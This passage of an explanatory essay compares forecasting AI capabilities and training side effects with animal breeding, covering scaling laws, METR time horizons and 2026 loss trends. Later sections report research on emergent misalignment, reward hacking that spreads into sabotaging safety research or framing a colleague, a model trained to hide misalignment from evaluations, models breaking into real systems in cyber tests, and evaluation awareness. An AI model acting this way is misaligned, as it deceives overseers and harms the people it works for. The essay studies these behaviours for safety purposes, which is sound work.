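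3. From the scores, it predicts whether the model could break into a real network that people are defending.
4. From what the model could do, it predicts what the model will tend to do, either when a criminal asks for help or when it is working by itself.

The first prediction has a good formula that has been fairly accurate, at least while the training method stays the same. The evidence beyond that is weaker.

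### From loss to task scores

If an ability appeared suddenly at a certain size, tests on smaller models would give no warning of it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collects apparent cases. On these tasks, models across a range of sizes scored no better than chance, but models above a certain size did much better.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method creates many of these jumps. If a task has a ten-token answer and gives credit only when all ten tokens are correct, a model with a 60% chance of getting each token right will succeed 0.6% of the time. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On BIG-Bench, a large test collection,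 over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two strict measures of this sort. When the researchers gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual.

Their explanation probably covers a large share of the cases, but Du and colleagues (2024) disputed that it covers all of them. They found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. For safety, the strict score is often the one that matters, because a hacking attempt usually fails if one of its ten steps is wrong. Partial-credit scores from small models are useful only if someone has measured them and knows how they convert into success.

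Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to particular wrong answers as well as to the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the three wrong answers 25%, 25% and 20%. It gets the question right. If a larger model gives the right answer 40% but one wrong answer 45%, it gets the question wrong, even though it gave the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did. Schaeffer and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They found that the relationship with computing power weakened at each step of the calculation from raw probabilities to final accuracy.

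Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined existing results for 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39%. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, went up and down, got worse with scale or jumped. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

According to the GPT-4 report, OpenAI predicted the model's performance on a set of programming problems fairly accurately before training had finished. But GPT-4 reversed the trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where earlier models had done worse as they got larger. Developers can get steadier forecasts by averaging many tasks, since errors on single tasks partly cancel, but an average is less useful in a safety case about two or three particular abilities.

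### Time horizons

Some forecasters extend a trend in task performance over time instead of predicting loss. The most influential trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time.

To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the agent each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had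 mixed results on the rest, so it didn't have an even chance on every two-hour task.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, it had shortened the estimate to about three and a half months, which raises growth from 3.3 times a year to roughly ten times. METR's latest capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the report's headline figures are a horizon of about one working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling every 3.6 months.

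A forecaster who applied the seven-month doubling time in March 2025 would have predicted that horizons would grow about sevenfold over the next 20 months, whereas a doubling every 3.6 months gives 47-fold growth. METR had mentioned in 2025 that progress might have sped up to a doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for that estimate.

The rate of growth is still better established than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow. Counting the humans' failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

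The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling of the time horizon may reflect different gains in capability at different points on the scale.

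Measurements are least reliable on the longest tasks, which are the ones that matter for the newest models. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and its November update added longer ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks of over eight hours, for example because the model had exploited the scoring.

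### From test scores to dangerous capability

METR chooses tasks that a computer can score, with clear instructions and no need for background knowledge. Real work and real crimes are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's time horizons with data on research tasks inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the horizons on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

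These ratios are rougher than they look, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Naam also answers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Still, the ratios' direction agrees with other evidence. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, gave its own staff's work to six models, including the two that top the index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

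Dividing every horizon by 33 would not be a sound basis for reassurance, because Naam finds that the ratio is growing. A criminal can also supply the judgment that a model lacks and leave it the well-defined parts, which suits the model better than working alone. This third prediction therefore depends mostly on expert opinion about what an attack requires, which is the part of the argument that the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case criticised.

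### From what a model can do to what it tends to do

Published scaling trends mostly concern abilities. Researchers have studied tendencies too, and the results are much less regular.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that when users described themselves and their views before asking a question, larger models more often gave the answer the user would prefer. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user over 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and AI research.

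*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren and colleagues, measures a model's honesty separately from the accuracy of its beliefs. The researchers first asked a model neutral questions to find out what it believed. Then they gave it a reason to say otherwise, such as the role of company spokesperson, and counted a statement that contradicted its belief as a lie. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, so a correct forecast of accuracy would not have shown how often the models lied.

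Hägele and colleagues asked in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) whether more capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by acting erratically. They ran the same tasks repeatedly and divided the errors into a consistent part and a random part. The random share grew as models reasoned for longer, in every task and model they measured. Its relationship with model size varied across experiments, though larger models were more erratic in several of them, so a developer could not take a single exponent from these results and apply it to the next model. Evaluation awareness also seems to grow with size, and it can distort the tests that measure the other tendencies.

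Tendencies are likely to be harder to forecast than abilities. Size and data limit a model's abilities, so developers can't give a small model a large model's knowledge just by choosing to. But during post-training, they can make the same base model more or less willing to refuse a request without changing N or D. A curve fitted to past tendencies therefore partly reflects what past developers chose to reward, and the next developer may choose differently.

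Forecasts of ability can still support a safety argument indirectly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a "chain of thought" that people or software can monitor. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured how much models can do without it. GPT-5.5 had an even chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes, and the length of question that models can answer at this success rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019. If the trend holds, a developer can use it to estimate how much longer monitors will be able to see most of the reasoning behind a complicated plan, but not whether the model would make such a plan.

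### The 2026 break in the loss trend

Predicting loss from computing power, the first step in the chain, looked the most reliable. In November 2026 it became clear that the trend in loss over time had changed abruptly.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed using loss as a shared measure for safety standards, since developers could use it to compare models and agree on limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he also released OpenAI's own loss figures, although they would show competitors where the company stood. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of OpenAI code, which the company kept out of training.

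overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Converted back into probabilities, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token 37%, GPT-4 gave it 40%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. The differences sound modest for such a large change in what the models can do.

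Two days later METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to loss against release date, with the bend placed where the fit was best. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Over the nine months after the bend, the old line would have given a fall of less than 0.02, while the new line gives about 0.12.

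The loss formula makes this more surprising. With DeepMind's original constants, each tenfold increase in parameters removes about 54% of the remaining loss due to the model's limited size. For Chinchilla, that loss would fall from 0.083 to 0.038 with the first tenfold increase and to 0.017 with the second. If developers scale up at a steady rate with unchanged methods, each year's improvement should be smaller than the last. An acceleration means they scaled up much faster, changed the method or data, or measured something differently.

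The measurement may explain part of it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the curve's shape is an artefact. The post also notes that OpenAI's models have split text into tokens differently since GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. That could distort comparisons with GPT-4, but it can't easily explain a bend nearly two years later. OpenAI's code is also a narrow kind of text, so training on more code might improve a model's results on it without improving them equally elsewhere.

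Another explanation comes from a LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the new model in roughly those terms. Much of this information was public, according to gw, who criticises METR for leaving the hypothesis out.

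A third possibility is that AI systems are now speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found signs of this at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suspects a simpler cause. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, when the company introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

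These explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was using up a backlog, the fast decline should end when the backlog runs out. If AI research is speeding itself up, the decline could continue or steepen. The two straight lines fit the data equally well in either case, so a forecaster has to choose between the explanations using knowledge of what OpenAI did.

Two broader measures of capability, one of them the Epoch index, show no break matching the faster fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note of 5 December about why. METR hypothesises that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, but it has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

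The mismatch previously went the other way. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Someone who judged capability by loss alone would have underestimated progress up to late 2025 and perhaps overestimated the acceleration in 2026.

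Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises this problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, so a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

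### Why the old curve gave no warning

A forecaster can vary only two quantities in the loss formula, the model size N and the amount of training data D. Data quality, network design and the training algorithm also affect the loss, but the formula reflects them only through its constants. When developers change one of these three, the constants change too, and the forecaster can't work out the new values from earlier training runs. A breeder would have the same difficulty after rams of another breed joined the flock, because the heritability and mean measured earlier would no longer apply.

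Scaling laws can leave out large gains from better data and training recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the public datasets and recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. A curve fitted to models trained with 2019 data and recipes would have missed both gains.

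Testing a new method on small models doesn't always show how much it will improve a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little or even do harm in small training runs but become valuable in large ones. A developer might see almost no effect from such a method at small scale, then use it in a large training run and get a much more capable model than forecast.

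A better choice of curve would have done little to help forecasters predict the earlier break, in 2024. Epoch AI calculates that after the first reasoning models appeared that September, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and scored each curve on how well it predicted later data that had been held back. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models in early 2024, because there were none to plot. The size of the change also depended on the test. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

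The people at OpenAI who were changing the pretraining method knew about the change months before the new models appeared in anyone's chart, but the scaling curve could not have shown it in advance. A safety case that relies on a scaling forecast should therefore state which training method and data the fit assumes, and the developer should withdraw the forecast when either changes substantially.

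### How a developer's position differs from a breeder's

Breeders could forecast well when they had many similar animals, took small steps, measured again each generation and could measure the trait they wanted. OpenAI's published record falls short on the number and similarity of cases. It has 13 models over about four years, and the slope after February 2026 depends on only a few of them. An analyst also can't hold everything but size constant across those models, whereas the Edinburgh sheep experimenters kept breed and pasture roughly constant.

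The steps are also larger, because developers build frontier models to surpass all earlier ones. The forecast matters most for abilities that no earlier model had. Loss on OpenAI's code is also only distantly related to the harm a regulator wants to prevent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said after the release that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

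Unlike a sheep breeder, who has to wait for the lambs, a developer can train dozens of small models cheaply before committing to a large one, and can measure the large one repeatedly during training. If the developer writes down a forecast in advance and the new model departs from it in either direction, the evidence from earlier models may no longer apply. The developer can then stop and run new tests before training the model further or releasing it.

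## Looking for changes in traits that nobody selected

Breeders who select for one trait usually change others as well. If they keep choosing the heaviest turkeys, they may get birds that walk badly, and even accurate weight records won't show it. Geneticists call these side effects correlated responses. They have a formula for predicting them, but it has been much less reliable than the breeder's equation. Training AI systems also produces side effects, and developers have no comparable formula for predicting them.

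### The formula for a side effect

The genetic correlation, r_G, is the correlation between animals' breeding values for two traits, and ranges from −1 to 1. Two traits can be genetically correlated because some genes affect both, or because a gene for one is near a gene for the other, so animals tend to inherit the two genes together.

Suppose a breeder selects on trait X and ignores trait Y. The predicted change in the average of Y in one generation is:

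CR_Y = i × h_X × h_Y × r_G × σ_Y

- i is the selection intensity, which is the selection differential divided by the standard deviation of X. Breeding from the best fifth of a flock gives about 1.4.
- h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities.
- σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y.

The formula follows from the breeder's equation. Selection on X raises the average breeding value for X by i × h_X standard deviations of breeding values. The average breeding value for Y changes by r_G times as many of its own standard deviations. Multiplying by h_Y × σ_Y converts that change into the units of Y.

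Say X is growth and Y is a score for leg strength, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Let i be 1.4, h_X 0.6, h_Y 0.5 and r_G −0.3. The predicted change in leg strength is 1.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.3) × 10 = −1.26 points per generation.

A breeder could easily miss a fall of that size. Individual animals differ by 10 points or more, and the breeder would have to score about 500 animals in each generation to tell the fall from chance. But if nothing else changes, the average after ten generations will be 87.4, and a typical animal will have weaker legs than about 90% of the original flock.

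### Why breeders predicted side effects badly

A breeder needs the heritability of growth to predict how growth will respond to selection, but predicting the side effects requires a separate correlation for every trait that might matter, including traits nobody has thought to record.

Correlations are also less stable than heritabilities. Every gene that affects a trait adds to the trait's variance, but a gene that affects two traits can push them in the same direction or in opposite directions, so the contributions to a correlation partly cancel. Suppose the genes that push both traits the same way contribute +10 and the others −13, for a total of −3. If selection makes some of the first group so common that the group's contribution falls by 10%, to +9, the total becomes −4, and the link between the traits is a third stronger.

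Researchers can follow side effects in microbes for thousands of generations. Tarkington and Zufall (2024), in *Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution*, grew 13 populations of a single-celled pond organism, most of them in different harmful chemicals, for at least 2,000 generations. They then measured how fast each population grew in the other chemicals. In about a quarter of the comparisons, a population had adapted to its own chemical and become worse at growing in another. More often it had improved in both, and in about a third of the comparisons it had improved more in a chemical it had never been exposed to than in its own. Side effects can therefore be helpful as well as harmful, and they can be larger than the intended effect. They can also differ between replicates. Tarkington and Zufall cite an experiment on bacteria in which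 adapting to one temperature generally made populations do worse at others, though many individual lines did not get worse and one improved.

Even a good estimate of the genetic correlation between two traits may not be enough to predict whether selection can change them independently. *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment on a butterfly whose wings carry several eyespots, each a set of black and gold rings. The genetic correlation between two eyespots was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.15, so these estimates gave little reason to expect size and colour to respond differently to selection. The team then tried for ten generations to make the two eyespots differ. They easily produced butterflies with one large eyespot and one small one, in combinations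 absent from the starting population, but failed almost completely to make the eyespots differ in colour. The response per unit of selection for colour was at most 0.04, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 when the team selected both eyespots in the same direction.

Allen and colleagues explain the difference by how the wing develops. Cells at the centre of each eyespot send out a chemical signal, and the strength of the signal sets the eyespot's size. The surrounding tissue's sensitivity to the signal determines which colour it makes at each signal level, and that sensitivity seems to be shared across much of the wing. When the researchers damaged wings where no eyespot normally grows, the new eyespots also had the selected colours, which fits the explanation. They allow that other factors may have contributed, and two traits in one species are a small sample. Still, in this case knowledge of the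 mechanism suggested a limit that was not apparent from the correlation.

### Turkeys' legs and cows' fertility

Turkeys provide unusually good data on side effects because breeding companies record so many birds. In *Genetic basis of leg health and its relationship with body weight*, Kapell, Hocking and colleagues (2017) analysed about 336,000 turkeys from four lines. Most of the researchers worked for Aviagen, the company that breeds them. Trained scorers watched each bird walk and scored its gait from 1 (smooth) to 5 (limping), so a positive correlation with weight means that heavier birds tend to walk worse. The last column below shows the results of applying the formula to their figures, with a selection intensity of 1.4 on weight and none on gait.

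| Line | Average weight at 18 weeks | Correlation of weight with poor gait, bird by bird | Genetic correlation | Predicted worsening of gait per generation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.1 kg | −0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 0.07 |
| B | 18.6 kg | 0.08 | 0.51 ± 0.03 | 0.12 |
| C | 13.2 kg | −0.06 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.05 |
| D | 12.4 kg | 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 0.16 |

A farmer who compared heavy and light birds in the same flock would have seen almost no connection between weight and gait. In lines A and C, the heavier birds even walked slightly better. This may be because lame or sick birds eat less and stay light, which hides the genetic link between high weight and poor gait. Selection for weight acts on the genetic part of the variation, so gait would worsen over generations even though comparing birds within one generation would not reveal the problem.

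The predicted harm also varies threefold between lines of the same species in the same company's breeding programme. Estimates for particular leg disorders vary even more. The genetic correlation between weight and tibial dyschondroplasia, a cartilage defect in the leg, was 0.41 in line D and −0.06 in line C. The standard error in line C was 0.13, so the true value could be modestly harmful, modestly helpful or zero.

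Another weakness of gait scores as a record of harm is that they can't show whether turkeys walk worse than they did decades ago. The scorers first watch about 30 birds to find out what is normal for that flock, and then aim to put 44–46% of the flock in the middle category, so the average is always close to 3. This works well for choosing the best walkers of the year, but measuring change over decades requires an unselected control line. Kapell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with one, in which males from a line selected for weight walked significantly worse than the controls. Similarly, AI developers who report only how a new model ranks against its contemporaries can't tell from those rankings whether models in general have become worse.

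The best-known side effect in dairy cattle is lower fertility. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, attribute much of the decline to unfavourable genetic correlations between fertility and the milk, fat and protein yields that breeders were selecting for. Inbreeding also contributed, because artificial insemination let a few popular bulls father many calves.

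The low heritability of fertility protects it from selection on other traits less than one might expect, because the formula contains the square root of the heritability. If only 4% of the variation in fertility were heritable, h_Y would be 0.2, and the correlated response would still be 40% as large as in the leg-strength example, where 25% of the variation was heritable.

Similar improvements can have different side effects when they have different causes, so the improvement alone doesn't show which side effects to expect. Beef cattle with a broken myostatin gene, such as Belgian Blues, have more difficult births, and fewer of their calves survive. Sheep with a mutation called callipyge look similarly muscular, but van Marle-Köster and Visser cite a study that found none of these problems in them, though their meat is tougher.

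### Adding the harmed trait to the index

Breeders deal with side effects by selecting on an index, which is a weighted sum of several traits. In the leg-strength example, suppose growth also has a standard deviation of 10, and that growth and leg strength are uncorrelated from animal to animal, as weight and gait nearly are in turkeys. Selecting on growth alone improves growth by 5.0 points a generation and lowers leg strength by 1.26 points. If the breeder instead ranks animals by growth + 0.36 × leg strength, leg strength stays the same and growth improves by 4.3 points, about 14% less than with selection on growth alone.

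Breeders can calculate that weight from records of both traits in related animals, without knowing any of the genes involved, but only if someone has noticed the leg problems. Veterinarians had described tibial dyschondroplasia in turkeys by 1967, and Aviagen's turkey programme began selecting on gait and other leg traits in the 1970s. It added footpad dermatitis, a skin ulcer on the foot, only more recently. Kapell and colleagues conclude that breeders can improve body weight and leg health together. Even the highest correlation they found is far from 1, which supports this, but they don't report how leg health has changed over the years.

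Dairy and meat breeders took longer to correct their breeding goals. Van Marle-Köster and Visser say that these goals favoured traits that were profitable and easy to record, and that health and welfare suffered as a result. Several countries have since moved to more balanced goals, but undoing the harm takes time. A selection index can protect only the traits it includes, and accurate measurement of welfare is still the bottleneck.

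### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 researchers reported that training a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*). They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, up from 0% before the training. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

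The researchers called this emergent misalignment and used control experiments to narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the misalignment. Neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests, which made it help people who asked for harmful things but did not make it malicious towards ordinary users. The most informative control used the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intention the code seems to express, a hypothesis they reached entirely from behaviour.

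The results also showed how easily a behavioural test could miss the effect. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on number sequences that often included numbers such as 666. The misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. When they asked the insecure-code models to answer in the form of Python code, misaligned answers became more common in all of them, including models that had seemed unaffected when asked ordinary questions.

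Other teams have found the effect after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, in models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models usually gave misaligned answers more often. But nearly all of these experiments used examples written by a language model. OpenAI researchers found that incorrect answers written by humans caused broad misalignment only when the trained model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

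The effect's existence is more certain than its size or duration. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends heavily on minor features of the training data. When a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, much of the improvement came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

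Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which misaligned behaviour counts only if it appears on prompts outside the training subject, its content also comes from outside that subject, and it doesn't simply reflect a loss of ability. The paper also points out that two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in entirely different ways. A single rate is like a breeder's score that combines lameness, infertility and bad temper.

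### Side effects of rewarding a cheat

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code and then sell it. A more likely route to the same problem is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. For instance, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may write one that exits before the tests run. If training rewards this, it selects for cheating, although nobody intended that.

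Anthropic researchers reported in late 2025 that models which learned to cheat in this way went on to misbehave more broadly, for example by sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the basic finding in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass them only by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, such as one in which it could frame a colleague for a financial violation. The model showed no such change in runs where it never learned to cheat.

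The Anthropic team also found a remedy, which Jose and Stastny confirmed. If the training instructions say that cheating is acceptable in this exercise, the model still learns to cheat but does not become broadly misaligned. Betley's control, in which the user asked for insecure code, gave a similar result. Another group tried the remedy on different models and found no measurable benefit, so developers can't yet rely on it.

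Jose and Stastny then tested whether they could protect a model in advance. Before the reward training, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. To check whether the model had absorbed this idea, they asked it directly, gave it related tasks, argued with it and had it judge its own cheating. It passed every kind of check. An assessor with only those results would have expected the later training to be harmless.

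Instead the model became more misaligned than an unprotected one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unprotected model's final scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs, and the supposedly protected model's from 0.37 to 0.55 across four. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and misbehaviour. Runs with the same set-up also ended with noticeably different amounts of side effect, much as breeders found with replicate lines.

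Behavioural tests can also miss such a change after it has happened. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 tasks in which it could cheat. The model took harmful actions when they would help it satisfy a grader, but it appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a reward for misbehaving. They found it very hard to tell from ordinary evaluations that anything was wrong.

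A similar problem has appeared outside deliberate experiments. After several Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution. Like the turkey breeders, it added the measurements after the harm had occurred.

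### What OpenAI found inside the model

To find out why narrow training had such broad effects, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large number of separate patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million. The search then went in stages:

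1. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most on a set of test questions.
2. They strengthened each of these artificially in the original model, which is called steering, to see whether it began to misbehave.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect and checked that weakening them made misaligned models behave better.
4. They read the texts that activated each of the ten most strongly.

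The most powerful feature, which the team called the "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Because a malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, training on bad advice would strengthen that character and its other behaviours too, much as a breeder selecting for one trait can change others affected by the same gene.

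The activity of the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It also gave an earlier warning than behaviour did. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The feature became noticeably more active with 5% bad examples, when the behavioural score was still 0%. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

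Behavioural experiments had already shown that the side effect existed, what kind of training caused it, and that the apparent intention behind the training examples mattered. Studying the model's internals added a likely reason the side effect was so broad, a way to increase or reduce it, and a warning sign that could appear while the behavioural test still detected nothing. A developer could use that warning sign as a breeder uses a genetic marker, even if "persona" turned out to be the wrong description of it.

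Wang and colleagues tested this alarm under favourable conditions, though. They already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for, had questions that reliably provoked it, and were comparing a model before and after a short period of training. The four most relevant features still ranked among the top 100 when the team used only the training examples and not the misalignment questions. But someone would have had to recognise those four as dangerous, and the team did not test whether it could confirm their effects without knowing the misbehaviour in advance.

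Later studies have mostly supported the account but complicated it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. By steering single features, they made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the likely source of the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that some other features weaken during the harmful training, and that restoring them also improves behaviour. A monitor that tracked only the rise of a toxic persona would miss this weakening.

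The most interesting result for prediction comes from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), which used a model's activations on the test questions, measured before any harmful training, to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If this holds up, it would help developers predict where side effects will occur, as genetic correlations do for breeders. But the paper describes some of its evidence as only potential signals, and *An Emergent Mirage* found little support for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment. Estimates of genetic correlations also varied between flocks, so developers would have to recheck any such predictor for each new model.

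### Does breeding give grounds for optimism?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano imagines breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (accepting correction). He thinks the results would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. He has also compared training a corrigible AI to breeding an animal for docility, which he considers much easier than breeding it to care about a particular complicated thing.

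A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, replied in a personal capacity that selection also changes traits nobody is monitoring. Breeders could not produce the bulldogs and pugs they wanted without also causing breathing problems. An AI model, which can vary in more ways than a dog, could pass all its tests and still differ from what its developers intended.

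Another participant objected that this makes training sound too arbitrary. Many different networks could fit the same training data, but training tends to find simple solutions rather than bizarre ones. On this view, the danger is that developers choose data whose simplest solution is not the one they wanted. The MIRI staff member agreed that training has this tendency but doubted that it was strong enough to solve the problem.

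Others think the comparison with breeding is too pessimistic about AI. Breeders must wait for useful variation to appear and can only choose among whole animals, whereas gradient descent, the training algorithm, corrects each of a model's weights slightly after every batch of examples. Language models can also represent ideas such as human welfare, which no dog's genes contain. Boudry and Friederich make a related argument in *The Selfish Machine?* against the fear that competition will produce selfish AI. They argue that selection by people with foresight is closer to domestication than to natural selection, and that people can select for docility. But they agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision, or went "feral", could be a grave danger.

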